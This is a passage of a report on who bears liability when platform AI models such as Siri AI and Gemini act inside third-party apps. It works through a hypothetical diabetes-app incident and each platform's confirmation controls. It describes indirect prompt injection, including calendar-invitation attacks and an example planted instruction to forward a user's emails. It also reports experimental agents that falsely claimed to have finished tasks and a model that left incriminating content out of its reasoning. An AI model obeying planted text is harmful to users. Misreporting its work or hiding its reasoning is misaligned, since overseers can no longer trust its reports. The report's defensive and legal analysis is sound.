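# Who answers for harm when a platform's AI model acts inside another developer's app

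## How an assistant comes to act inside someone else's app

A platform assistant is an AI assistant that is built into an operating system and can act in the apps on a phone or computer, including apps that other companies wrote. Examples include Siri AI on Apple's devices and Gemini on Android. A person who wants to reorder medical supplies may no longer have to open the supplier's app, because the assistant can choose the product and place the order. When such an action causes a loss, several parties might be responsible: the company that made the operating system, the company that supplied the AI model (if that was a different company), the company that wrote the app, and the user who made the request. Which of them has to pay depends on who controlled which step, so this section explains those steps before the report discusses the law.

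These assistants are new. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, as an assistant that could search a user's messages, emails and photos and take actions across apps, and released it on September 14. In the European Union, Apple planned to start with only the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, leaving out the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, which will matter for claims there. In February, McCullough (2026), Google's vice president for Android development, wrote in *The Intelligent OS* that Gemini could already handle tasks in calendar, notes and to-do apps on phones from several manufacturers.

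### From a request to an action

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a guide for Android developers, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list.

To gather context, the assistant first calls the email app's search function, and the text of Lisa's email goes to the model with the user's request. The model then picks a function that adds items to a list in a different app and fills in its arguments, the values the function needs, which here are the names of the ingredients. The operating system passes that call to the shopping-list app, which runs its own code to add the items to the list. In a longer task, the app's result returns to the model, which may choose another function, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer.

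An assistant can act in the shopping-list app because the app's developer declared an exposed function, which is an action or data query that an assistant can call. On Android, the developer marks the function in the app's code, which adds it to a registry that Google built into the operating system. An assistant can search the registry and call the functions it finds, though Google requires a special permission even to check whether another app's function is switched on. On Apple's systems, the developer writes an "app intent" and can fit it to one of Apple's schemas, which are templates for common actions such as deleting photos or setting a timer. An intent that fits a schema becomes a tool that Siri's model can select.

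The developer decides whether a function exists and what it does when it runs, but not when the assistant calls it or with what values. In Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk at the company's June developer conference, two Apple engineers said that the model determines both. This division of control underlies most of the legal questions, because a developer can fairly say that it wrote the function but did not call it, and an OS vendor can fairly reply that nobody forced the developer to make the function available to the assistant.

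After the model chooses an action and before the app executes it, the operating system can refuse the call or show a confirmation, which asks the user to approve the action. The permission controls behind this differ between platforms.

An assistant can also use screen automation to act in an app that exposes no functions, operating the visible interface much as a person would. McCullough presented this to developers as a way to reach users of assistants "with zero code". The first version was a beta on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, for selected food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. Users could watch the task and take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert them before a purchase. The model still chooses the action, but the app's developer has not declared which actions an assistant may take.

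### Text that works as a command

If Lisa's email had contained, along with the recipe, a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's last ten emails to some address, the model would have received that sentence too. This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for the user, in order to redirect what the model does. The attacker does this without talking to the assistant or touching the phone. The planted text is called the injected instruction.

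The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the company's standing guidance and the email as one run of words, which it continues by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Nothing in this process separates instructions the model should follow from text it should only read. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, such as the one for a surname. Programmers can prevent this because a database can accept the command and the surname separately. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency's post also warned that there may never be a complete fix, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported.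 The agency calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers whom an outsider can talk into using them.

Developers can wrap outside text in tags that mark it as untrusted, a technique Apple's engineers call spotlighting. The engineers recommend it but class it as a probabilistic protection, since an attacker can word the injection to cancel the label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes tags and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One of the stronger designs it lists is a separate program, outside the model, that decides which content may authorise an action, but the survey treats this as a direction for research. No company in the chain can promise that its model will ignore a planted instruction, so an argument about fault has to be mostly about what the company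 did to limit the damage once the model followed one.

Apple's engineers name two ways an injection can harm the user. In "data poisoning", the attacker changes the details of an action the user requested, so that a message meant for the user's mother, for example, goes to the attacker. In "action poisoning", the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. In their example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to the address.

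The difference between changing the details of a requested action and taking an unrequested one is likely to matter a good deal when someone argues that the user authorised what happened. A user who asked for a message to be sent authorised a message, if not that one, while a user who asked for a summary didn't authorise any message. Confirmations also seem to work less well against changed details, because people skim them and the prompt describes an action the user expects, with only the address wrong.

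A function that looks harmless can also be exploited. The Apple talk uses an imaginary app for tea drinkers, with a function that sets a brewing timer. The timer can carry a text label, which the model writes. An injected instruction can therefore cause the model to copy that instruction into the label, and the text enters the model's context again when the user next asks for a list of timers.

The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that the risk becomes serious when a system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Apple's engineers widen the third item to any action with side effects. The day after the announcement, Sullivan (2026) pointed out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that a phone assistant with Siri's new abilities has all three.

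In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used text in a Google invitation to attack Gemini-powered assistants that were in public use. Their project page lists outcomes including deleting calendar events, sending out the user's emails through the browser, streaming the user's video over Zoom, and opening the windows and starting the boiler in the victim's apartment. Several of these actions took place outside the calendar, where the text had entered. These were research demonstrations, which don't by themselves show how often such attacks succeed.

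### Who is involved

The OS vendor makes the operating system and sets the rules for access to apps. The model provider supplies the AI model that chooses the assistant's actions. The app developer is the company or person who wrote the app in which the assistant acts. The user made a request, and the attacker wrote the injected instruction.

One company may hold more than one of these roles. On a Pixel phone, Google is both OS vendor and model provider. If the poisoned invitation came in through Google Calendar, Google also wrote the app that let the text in, though the damage may happen in a different app. Companies can also share a role. McCullough's showcase for exposed functions was Gemini fetching cat pictures from Samsung Gallery on a Galaxy S26. Google made Android and Gemini, while Samsung made the phone, the Gallery app and One UI, its version of Android. Samsung is therefore the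 app developer, and it arguably shares the role of OS vendor with Google.

The attacker is most clearly at fault, but usually nobody can collect damages from them. They can use a false name, live abroad and have no assets worth suing for. Sending a calendar invitation takes little more than an account, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote injected texts that contained no private information and could be sent unchanged to many users, because the assistant filled in the personal details from data it was already allowed to read.

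One exception is the attacker in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a seller or something like one, who plants text in material about its own product so that assistants will promote it. A seller ordinarily has a name and a bank account. When the attack comes through a stranger's invitation, the injured user can realistically bring claims only against the companies, which are left to claim against each other.

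### Google's part in Siri AI

Siri AI's model provider is not easy to identify. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), they said the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a more personal Siri. In June, Apple presented five such models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", two that run on the device and three that run on servers.

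Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters that Apple uses neither the models Google deploys to its customers nor the infrastructure Google uses to deploy them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple's models were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacDailyNews, 2026, *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant*). On this account, Apple used outputs from Google's models to improve its own but did not put Gemini inside Siri.

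But Subramanya was describing four of the five models. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, matters most here because Apple assigns it "agentic tool use", which means choosing and calling functions. It runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, within an extension of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling requests on servers without storing the user's data. Apple writes that all its models started from a common foundation but does not say whose it was. Sullivan relays a Bloomberg report that the largest model derives from a specialised Gemini of about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year. The report is unconfirmed, but it is compatible with what Federighi said, since a version of Gemini made specially for Apple is not one that Google deploys to its customers.

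The best reading is that Apple holds both roles for Siri AI, because it put its own name on the models, did at least the later training, and runs them in its own product. Google supplies model technology and, for Cloud Pro, data-centre capacity. Whether Google could owe anything directly to an injured user depends partly on where Cloud Pro came from, which is unclear from the public record.

### An invented incident

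This report uses one hypothetical case to test how contracts and statutes apply. A small developer sells a diabetes-diary app where people record their blood-sugar readings and insulin doses. The developer has exposed four functions to the platform's assistant: read diary entries, email a report, order supplies, and change a dose reminder. A stranger sends a calendar invitation whose description contains instructions meant to manipulate the assistant.

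Over the following days, 700 users of the app ask the assistant to check the week's appointments and email a diary report to their clinic. The assistant reads the calendar, including the invitation. It emails the health records to an address the stranger chose and then orders $640 of supplies. In one case it also changes a dose reminder, and that user takes insulin at the wrong time and ends up in hospital. This could realistically happen to only one of the 700 users, because a model does not always respond to the same text in the same way. The email is an action the users requested, with its details changed, but they never requested the order or the change to the reminder.

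| Loss | Amount | Who is out of pocket at first |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted orders, 700 × $640 | $448,000 | The users |
| Hospital care for one user | $28,000 | That user, or an insurer |
| Notices to users about the disclosure | $35,000 | The app developer |
| Total | $511,000 | |

The first line assumes that no seller accepts returns and no bank issues refunds. The total also excludes any harm from the disclosure itself, although 700 people's medical records are now in a stranger's inbox and some of those people may mind that more than the $640. Two facts are left open because the answers depend on them: which company's platform the users had, and whether a confirmation appeared before any of the actions and, if so, what it told them.

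In a variant of the incident, the developer exposed nothing to the assistant, which instead worked through the diary app's screens to export the report, type in the stranger's address, fill the basket and move the reminder. The losses are the same. Google's February beta did not cover health apps, so the variant assumes that screen automation has spread somewhat further. In the main version, the developer chose to make ordering and dose reminders available to an assistant, and perhaps should have thought harder about it. The developer in the variant built an app for people to use by hand, and another company decided that an assistant could use it too.

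## Finding out what each company controlled on iOS, Android and Windows

The two versions of the diary-app incident differ only in whether the developer let the assistant into the app. Responsibility also depends on who rated the danger of the action, in advance or at the time, and who decided whether the user saw a confirmation. An argument about responsibility goes wrong if it assigns any of these decisions to the wrong company.

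Apple, Google and Microsoft each divide control with app developers differently, and on Apple's systems the division can differ between two functions of the same app. The companies' statements to developers are good evidence of how they designed the controls, but weaker evidence of what happened on a particular device. Many of the controls are still in preview, so it matters which version the device was running when the harm occurred.

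### Apple's ratings for actions that fit a schema

A developer who fits an app intent to one of Apple's schemas also adopts Apple's assessment of the action's risk. Each schema carries what Apple's engineers call risk metadata, a label that reflects the action's side effects. For instance, the schema for deleting photos is labeled destructive, so any app function that adopts it automatically gets that label. The engineers said that sending data out and changing shared content can also be risky.

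When Siri's model picks an intent, the operating system runs a check called Risk Evaluation before it makes the call. The check combines the label with the current state of the system. If the combined risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm, and the developer's code does not run if the user declines.

The brewing timer from Apple's talk shows why the risk label alone isn't enough. An attacker can hide instructions in the timer's text, but having to approve every timer would be tiresome. Apple therefore uses the state of the system to decide whether a timer needs confirmation. The engineers didn't list what that state includes. A sensible version would include whether the model has just read a stranger's text, but that is a guess.

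This makes an incident harder to reconstruct. Two people could make the same request of the same app on the same day, and only one might see a prompt. In Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on the company's developer forum, an engineer wrote only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects. So the 700 diary users may not all have had the same experience, and one user's screenshot of a confirmation is weak evidence of what the other 699 saw. The developer couldn't have predicted which users would see a prompt.

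The same engineer explained that the developer can ask again, because an intent can request its own confirmation from inside the code that performs the action. A similar answer in another Apple forum thread, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, was that the system triggers its checks through risk evaluation and that a developer can also configure them for certain situations. Apple's check comes before the developer's code starts, and the developer can add another while it runs. If no confirmation appeared before a harmful action, both companies missed a chance to show one, though one may have had a much better reason than the other.

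Apple's rule for the lock screen is clearer. Siri answers requests on a locked phone, so a thief could use it to reach the owner's apps. Each intent therefore has an authentication policy, which determines whether the user must unlock the phone before the action runs. Schemas come with a default policy, which a developer may make stricter but not weaker. If a developer sets a weaker policy, the app fails to build and Apple's programming tools show an error message with the minimum allowed. For an intent without a schema, the developer sets the policy.

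The lock-screen rule would have done little to protect the diary users, who were holding their own phones. Unlocking a phone shows that the owner was present, but not that they approved of sending a health record to a stranger.

Apple also seems to control how a call reaches an app. Someone questioning Apple's engineers at a developer session assumed that one app cannot call another app's intents directly and has to go through Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's tool for building automations. If that is right, another company's app could have triggered the diary app's functions only through Apple's software.

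Users can also restrict what the new Siri reaches and uses, according to Klosowski (2026) in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. But turning on Siri AI also merges it with Spotlight, the phone's search, so a person who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or a contact also invokes Siri. Someone who has never opened the settings has hardly decided what Siri can access.

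### Apps that run their own agent

Apple also offers developers the Foundation Models framework, a toolkit for building an agent into the app. The user then talks to the diary app rather than to Siri. The agent may call the same code for ordering supplies, but the controls differ because the developer has to write them.

Apple's engineers showed developers where to insert checks on these agents but described no automatic risk rating for them. One place is a callback, a piece of the developer's code that the framework runs each time the model calls a tool, before the tool starts. If the callback raises an error, the tool doesn't run. In the sample code, the callback requests the user's approval for an order of tea and lets every other tool run without it. The function that requests approval is a placeholder that the developer has to replace.

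If a diary developer copied that sample and replaced the tea order with the supply order, the app would ask for confirmation before a purchase but not before changing a dose reminder. The framework guarantees that the check runs, but it can't ensure that the developer chose the right tools to check.

A second callback lets the developer edit the text that goes into the model. The developer can tag outside content as untrusted, or remove personal data so that an attacker can't steal it through an injected instruction. These edits last for one pass through the model, so the developer's code has to either store them or apply them again on the next pass. This is easy to get wrong in an agent that loops through several tools.

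With this kind of agent, the developer selects the model, writes its instructions, decides which tools and outside text it gets, and writes the checks. Apple may still provide the model, since the sample uses the one on the device, but the developer makes nearly every decision about how to use it. An investigator should therefore establish early whether the user was talking to Siri or to an assistant inside the app. Users may not remember, and one app can offer both.

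### Custom actions in the November preview

Until recently, Siri AI could not use most of the diary app's functions. According to *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026), Siri could handle free-form requests only in set domains such as calendar, reminders and messages. Developers of other apps mostly had to rely on a fixed spoken phrase that included the app's name.

On November 3, 2026, Apple released a preview that removes this limit. A developer can now mark any app intent as a tool, up to 40 per app, and Siri's model can call it in response to an ordinary request. Siri processes these requests on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Apple told developers that schemas are still the best way to get Siri to respond, because it has already tested them. Developers can release apps with the new tools on the App Store in spring 2027.

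*Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an announcement in which Apple gives placing an order as an example of a custom action. The diary app's supply order fits that example fairly closely, which raises the problem of who rates the risk of an action that has no schema.

Apple's June talk doesn't settle this. The engineers said every intent has risk metadata, but the only way they described for an intent to get it was to adopt a schema. In Apple's *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an intent could declare its own risk level in a form the system would act on. The question was asked in a session about the Foundation Models framework, and the engineer who replied suggested asking in the main forums. The engineer in the earlier thread on confirmations had told developers without a schema that they could request a confirmation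 themselves, but that was before the preview.

Apple's system could infer the risk of a custom action from the function's name and description, or it could treat every action without a schema as dangerous until shown otherwise. In both cases Apple would still be rating the risk, but with less knowledge than it has of its own templates. A custom action might also get no meaningful rating, so that only the state of the system counts. A cautious developer would write its own confirmation for anything that spends money or sends out health records. A developer that doesn't will have trouble blaming Apple, unless Apple's documentation led it to expect that the system would ask the user to confirm.

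The preview also gives developers more influence over which action the model picks. An app can now include skills, which are text files with instructions for complicated requests. According to Apple guidance quoted in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026), a skill can specify which intent Siri should use for each step, in what order, "or what not to do". Siri loads the file while working on the request, and Voorhees reports that a skill can chain up to 32 tool calls.

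A developer who ships a skill will find it harder to claim that it wrote the function but had nothing to do with the call. If the diary app had a skill that told Siri to reorder supplies whenever a report showed the user running low, the developer's text might have contributed to the $640 orders along with the stranger's. A skill could also have helped protect the user by telling Siri never to change a dose reminder unless the user mentioned it, although an injected instruction might still override that. An investigator should therefore ask for the skill files that shipped with the app.

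The user also has less say in the choice. Benjamin Mayo, a journalist whom Tsai quotes, writes that people often will not have to name the app. If a ride-sharing app is showing a trip in progress, Siri will apply a request to change the address to that app. When a diary user says "send my report to the clinic", Siri may therefore choose both the app and the function.

Developers may find that they have only limited control over which system features can use a function they expose. Anders Borum, a developer in the same collection, welcomed the change but wanted a way to expose an intent only to Siri AI. Borum said developers sometimes want one version of an action for Shortcuts and another for Siri.

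### Exposed functions on Android

Android's controls mostly restrict which programs can call an app's functions. Google requires a program to hold the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission before it can find or run functions that another app exposes. Ordinary apps can hold this permission, as well as assistants like Gemini, so the caller isn't necessarily Google's software.

The permission alone isn't enough, though. In Android's source code as of early 2026, the system also kept a list of approved assistants, identified by name and by their makers' digital signatures. It recorded whether each assistant had access to each app. The user could grant or refuse access, and that decision overrode an administrator's. But the system could also grant access in advance to preinstalled software. A user whose phone came with Gemini already approved may never have been asked, which weakens any argument that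 the user chose to give the assistant access to the app.

Before a call reaches the app, Android checks the caller's identity, whether the employer's policy blocks the call on a work phone, the access record, and whether the function is switched on. None of these checks distinguishes showing a photo from ordering $640 of supplies. Android has no equivalent of Apple's risk labels to trigger a confirmation, so any confirmation has to come from the assistant or the app.

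The app developer has more levers here than the phrase "exposed function" suggests:

- It can switch a function off, and its choice overrides the default that shipped with the app. No other app can make this change.
- Android tells the app which program is calling, so the developer can serve one assistant and refuse another.
- The developer's code can reject the values it receives. Google's sample function for creating a task returns an error if both the title and the content are missing, and an email function could in the same way refuse any address that the user hadn't saved.

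The incident unfolded over several days, so a developer who had built a remote off switch for ordering could have stopped the later orders after the first complaint. Without the switch, the developer would have had to publish an update and wait for people to install it.

Developers influence the model's choice on Android too. They write the description an assistant reads for each function, and they can add app-wide notes on how the functions work together and what the limits are. These notes serve roughly the same purpose as Apple's skills, and an investigator should read them for the same reason.

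Google promises in *Android’s Agentic Future* that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to and can reach only the apps the user allows. Google also designed it to require the user's confirmation before a purchase. Users were to get a setting later in 2026 for turning on automation app by app, and the phone's Privacy Dashboard was to show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used.

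Even if Gemini followed the first two promises exactly, the diary users would still suffer most of the harm. They started the assistant themselves when they asked it to check the calendar and email a report, and they had presumably allowed it into both apps. The injected instruction then took over that task. Only the promise about purchases would have added an obstacle, and it covers the order but not the emailed records or the dose reminder. Google also said it was building new safeguards into Android itself against prompt injection, but it did not describe them.

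As of May 2026, the connection between exposed functions and Gemini was in a private preview, and only a limited number of apps and assistants could use the whole system. Any developer could write and test an exposed function, but Google decided whether Gemini could call it. If Google admitted the diary app, it would be fair to ask what Google looked at when it let in an app that handles insulin doses.

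### Screen automation, and whether a developer can refuse it

With screen automation, Android opens the app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant receives screenshots of it and sends back taps, swipes and text. In the early-2026 code, only assistants with a recognised signature could start a session, and the phone had to be unlocked. Android also asked the user for consent, offering to allow the automation once, always allow it or refuse it. If the user picked "always", Android did not ask again for the same assistant.

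All of those checks involve the assistant, the phone and the user, but not the app's developer. That may suit a pizza chain that wants orders, but neither McCullough's post nor Google's later account of its safeguards mentions a way for a developer to opt out.

Google chose which apps the February beta covered, and McCullough wrote that the company was building experiences with a small set of developers. Some developers of the chosen apps may therefore have agreed to take part, but McCullough doesn't say in the post that Google needed their agreement. Google's control of the list doesn't by itself give developers a right to refuse.

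A developer could try some indirect defences. Android has long let apps mark a screen as secure to keep it out of ordinary screenshots, as banking apps often do. An assistant that relies on screenshots might be unable to read that screen. But the setting exists for a different purpose, Google hasn't said it applies here, and it would stop patients from taking a screenshot to show their doctor. Adding an "Are you sure?" button inside the app may not help much either, because the assistant can tap it.

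That last point affects how much protection the developer's own safeguards provide. In the main version of the incident, a confirmation written by the developer would interrupt the assistant and wait for a person. In the variant, the assistant handles the same prompt as another screen in the task, so the user has to rely on the confirmation Gemini shows. Google later said that Gemini requires confirmation before a purchase, which is a stronger commitment than the alert before "sensitive tasks" that McCullough described in February. Neither commitment mentions sending health records, though "sensitive tasks" might include it.

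So a developer in Google's ecosystem can decline to expose functions and still find an assistant working in its app. It probably can't prevent this except by asking Google to exclude the app. The developer in the variant can therefore credibly deny that it invited the assistant in, which leaves Google with more to explain.

### Agent accounts and connectors on Windows

Microsoft built its controls around the user account, which Windows already uses to decide what a program may open. In the previews it documented in late 2025, an AI agent ran under its own account in a contained session called an agent workspace. The feature was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on for the whole computer. The user chose whether an agent could read personal folders such as Documents and Desktop.

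On Windows, the counterpart of an exposed function is a tool in an agent connector. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents find and call tools. Windows keeps a registry of the connectors on the computer. Microsoft supplied connectors for File Explorer and the system settings, and other developers could register their own. Microsoft planned for Windows to sit between the agent and the connector and to get the user's consent before a particular agent used a particular tool.

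This kind of consent covers access, and the user may give it long before the harmful action. A user who lets an agent use the diary app's connector in March has not reviewed an order the agent places in June. The protocol lets a tool's author mark the tool as read-only or destructive, but the agent's maker may ignore this hint. Judging how risky each action is falls mainly to the agent's maker.

That company may well not be Microsoft, because other companies can supply agents for Windows. Microsoft would then be the OS vendor but not the model provider, a split that is harder to find on an iPhone. The agent's separate account lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which should help an investigator. Microsoft was still changing these features when it documented them, so a claimant would need the documentation for the version installed on the computer.

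### The incident in the table

The table sets out the usual holder of each decision. For Android, it assumes that the assistant is Gemini.

| Route to the action | Who exposes it | Who chooses it and fills in the values | Who rates the risk | Who can require a confirmation | Whose code executes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI, action with a schema | App developer | Apple's model | Apple | Apple, and the developer in its own code | App developer's |
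| Siri AI, custom action (preview) | App developer | Apple's model, with guidance from any skills the developer wrote | Unclear | The developer; Apple's part is unclear | App developer's |
| App's own agent on Foundation Models | App developer | The model the developer selected, under the developer's instructions | App developer | App developer | App developer's |
| Android, exposed function | App developer, with Google's admission during the preview | Google's model | Google, through Gemini's design | Google in Gemini, and the developer in its own code | App developer's |
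| Android, screen automation | Google and the user | Google's model | Google | Google in Gemini | App developer's, through its ordinary screens |
| Windows, connector | Connector's developer | The agent's model | Agent's maker, with hints from the connector's developer | Microsoft for access, the agent's maker for the action | Connector's developer's |

On an iPhone, the diary app's functions belong in more than one row. Emailing a report sends data out, which is one of the risks Apple's engineers named. If that function fits one of Apple's schemas, there is a fair chance that the users saw a confirmation, though its legal effect is a separate matter. Ordering supplies is a custom action, so it belongs in the row where the source of the rating is unclear. That action also couldn't reach ordinary users through the App Store before spring 2027.

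The dose reminder is the most troubling of the three. Reminders are one of Siri's established domains, so the function might well fit a schema and get Apple's label. But changing a private reminder doesn't delete anything, send anything out or touch shared content. It involves none of the risks the engineers named, yet it put someone in hospital. Apple's label describes a type of action, and the same template would cover an insulin dose and a dentist's appointment. The developer knew which one the reminder was for. If the legal question is who was best placed to see this danger, the developer of a diabetes app is a stronger candidate than Apple, even though Apple rated the action.

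On Android, a confirmation should have appeared before each of the 700 orders under Google's commitment on purchases. If none appeared, Gemini didn't work as Google had designed it, which is a simpler complaint to make than that Google should have designed it differently. No such commitment covers the emailed reports or the changed reminder, so the argument there would be about what Google ought to have done and whether the developer should have filled the gap. In the variant, the developer had little opportunity to fill it.

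In every version, the diary app's own log records that the app emailed the reports, placed the orders and moved the reminder. The supplier's invoices probably carry the app's name as well. A clinic or an insurer reading these records could easily conclude that the developer's software decided to take these actions, and would send its first complaint to the developer.

The log proves only that a company's code executed the call, not that the company chose to make it. With Siri or Gemini, a model run by another company made that choice after reading a stranger's invitation, which the diary app may never have received. Evidence of the choice has to come from the operating system or from the company that runs the assistant. Android's early-2026 code kept a history of which assistant had called which app, but it deleted the entries after seven days.

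Correcting the mistake doesn't clear the developer, which exposed a function that moves insulin reminders and could have required confirmation before the function ran. But the claimant has to prove the exposure and the missing check as faults in themselves instead of relying on the log. The log would be a better guide if the diary app had run its own agent on Foundation Models, because the developer would then also have selected the model, written its instructions and decided which calls to let through. The log would be most misleading in the screen-automation variant, where the app may have recorded only taps on its own buttons, as if the patient had made them.

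## Tracing the injected instruction and judging whether it could have been stopped

The diary app's log shows that the app changed a dose reminder, but the user who ended up in hospital also has to prove that the stranger's invitation reached the model and caused it to make the change. Otherwise, the change could have been an ordinary mistake by the model, a bug in the app, or an edit the user made and forgot. A model mistake and an app bug would lead to different defendants, and if the user made the edit, there would be no one to sue.

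### The records and how long they last

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What is hard to prove without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation, with its sender and time of arrival | That the instructions existed and reached this user | The user and the calendar provider | Until someone deletes or edits it | That anyone attacked the user |
| The text the model received and the action it chose | That the model read the invitation before it acted | The company that runs the assistant, if anyone | Perhaps no time at all for Siri AI | That the invitation caused the action |
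| The function call and its values | What the assistant asked the app to do | The app developer, if its code logs calls | As long as the developer chooses | Whether the model or the app's code produced the wrong address |
| The caller's identity | Which program made the call | The OS vendor or the phone itself | Seven days in Android's early-2026 code | Whether an assistant, another program or the user acted |
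| The confirmation | Whether a prompt appeared, its wording and the response | Whichever company showed it | Depends on that company | Whether the user approved this particular action |

The calendar invitation is easy to save but may be lost, because a user who finds it will probably want to delete it and the stranger who sent it may be able to cancel or rewrite it. A screenshot preserves the visible words. An exported copy is better because it usually includes the sender's address and can include text that the calendar app doesn't display.

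The record of what the model read matters most, but for Siri AI it may not exist, because Apple designed Private Cloud Compute not to keep users' data. Someone who keeps a health diary would ordinarily want that protection, but here it removes their best evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, requires 30 days of data retention for its model Claude Fable 5, for safety monitoring, according to the newsletter Natural20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have that model use tools. Such monitoring might have raised an alert during the session even if the user noticed nothing.

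Android can delete entries from the phone's access history quickly. The diary users would probably learn about the orders from a parcel or a card statement, and a monthly statement could arrive three weeks after the entry was deleted. An investigator should therefore copy the access history first, then export the invitation, and write to the companies straight away asking them to keep whatever records they have.

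### Proving the link without the model's record

A claimant can sometimes prove the link from the other records. The stranger's email address appears in the invitation and presumably nowhere else in the users' data, so if the app's log shows a report going to that address, the model almost certainly took it from the invitation. The number of victims is also evidence, because coincidence is not a plausible explanation when 700 people with the same invitation all send their records to the same stranger within days.

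The change to the dose reminder is harder to trace. It affected only one user, so there is no pattern, and a new time such as 9 p.m. is much less distinctive than an email address. It would help if the invitation named that time, but otherwise the claimant would badly need the record of what the model read.

Rerunning the incident is a poor way to establish what happened. If the invitation changes a reminder in about one run out of 700, an expert would need roughly 2,100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The runs would have to use the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then. A successful rerun would show that the invitation can cause the change, but not that it did so that day.

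Asking the assistant what happened is less reliable. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of a computer, and twenty researchers probed them for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed it hadn't. One agent disabled its own email program, supposedly to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. These were experimental agents with few restrictions, so the results don't show how often Siri or Gemini would misreport. But any assistant explaining an earlier action is generating new text, which can be wrong even when it sounds specific.

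The researchers also found that people could impersonate an agent's owner. An investigator should therefore look for an identity that the operating system verified, such as a program's digital signature, instead of relying on a display name.

The model's written reasoning, if a company kept it, doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so reasoning that never mentions the invitation is weak evidence that the invitation had no effect.

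A confirmation record proves that someone tapped a button and, at best, what the prompt contained. To measure how planted text affects approval, Wang and colleagues ran the same decisions with and without a seller's planted instructions and counted how often simulated users authorised the seller's product. The instructions raised that rate by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. The simulated users were all AI models, and the product always met their basic requirements, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to a person looking at a prompt about insulin. But the results suggest that a user can sincerely approve something because of what an attacker wrote. An investigator should save both the prompt and whatever the assistant told the user before it appeared.

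In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a "traceability gap" that widens when one company's agent hands work to another's. If Siri passed a request to an agent inside the diary app, an investigator would have to explain the choices of two models. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete log is little use if it can't connect an action to a company. Some of the technology already exists, including the OpenTelemetry project's published conventions for tracing an agent's tool calls, but Srinivasan finds no legal duty to use it.

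Such a duty would conflict with privacy promises like Apple's if the companies had to store the logs. The logs could instead stay on the user's phone for several months, and the user could decide whether to release them.

### Two earlier attacks and their repairs

If the records show an injection, the next question is whether a careful company would have prevented it. That depends partly on what the companies already knew, and researchers had publicly demonstrated similar attacks in 2025.

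EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Microsoft's email and documents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes it as showing that an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user. In an attack like this, the company can't blame the user for a careless tap. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft ran both the assistant and the connected apps, which made it much easier to say who had to repair the flaw than it would be with the diary app.

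The calendar-invitation study by Nassi and colleagues is closer to the invented incident, because the planted text arrived in the same way and triggered actions elsewhere. The researchers reported their findings to Google, which deployed specific defences. In a June 2025 post on its layered defences for Gemini, Google listed calendar invites, emails and documents as places where such instructions could be hidden. It also described a yellow banner that tells users when Gemini's response has been removed for security reasons (Google, 2025). That banner may be the first sign of an attack that a user sees, so it is worth taking a screenshot of it.

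These repairs blocked specific attack routes but did not fix the underlying weakness. After June 2025, though, Google could hardly argue that an attack through a calendar invitation was unforeseeable, and other companies could read the same post.

### The RSAC test of Apple's model

Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, tested the language model that Apple puts on its devices and lets other companies' apps use. They assumed that an app gives the model emails or web pages and that an attacker controls part of the text. As far as they could tell, Apple filtered both the model's input and its output for harmful content.

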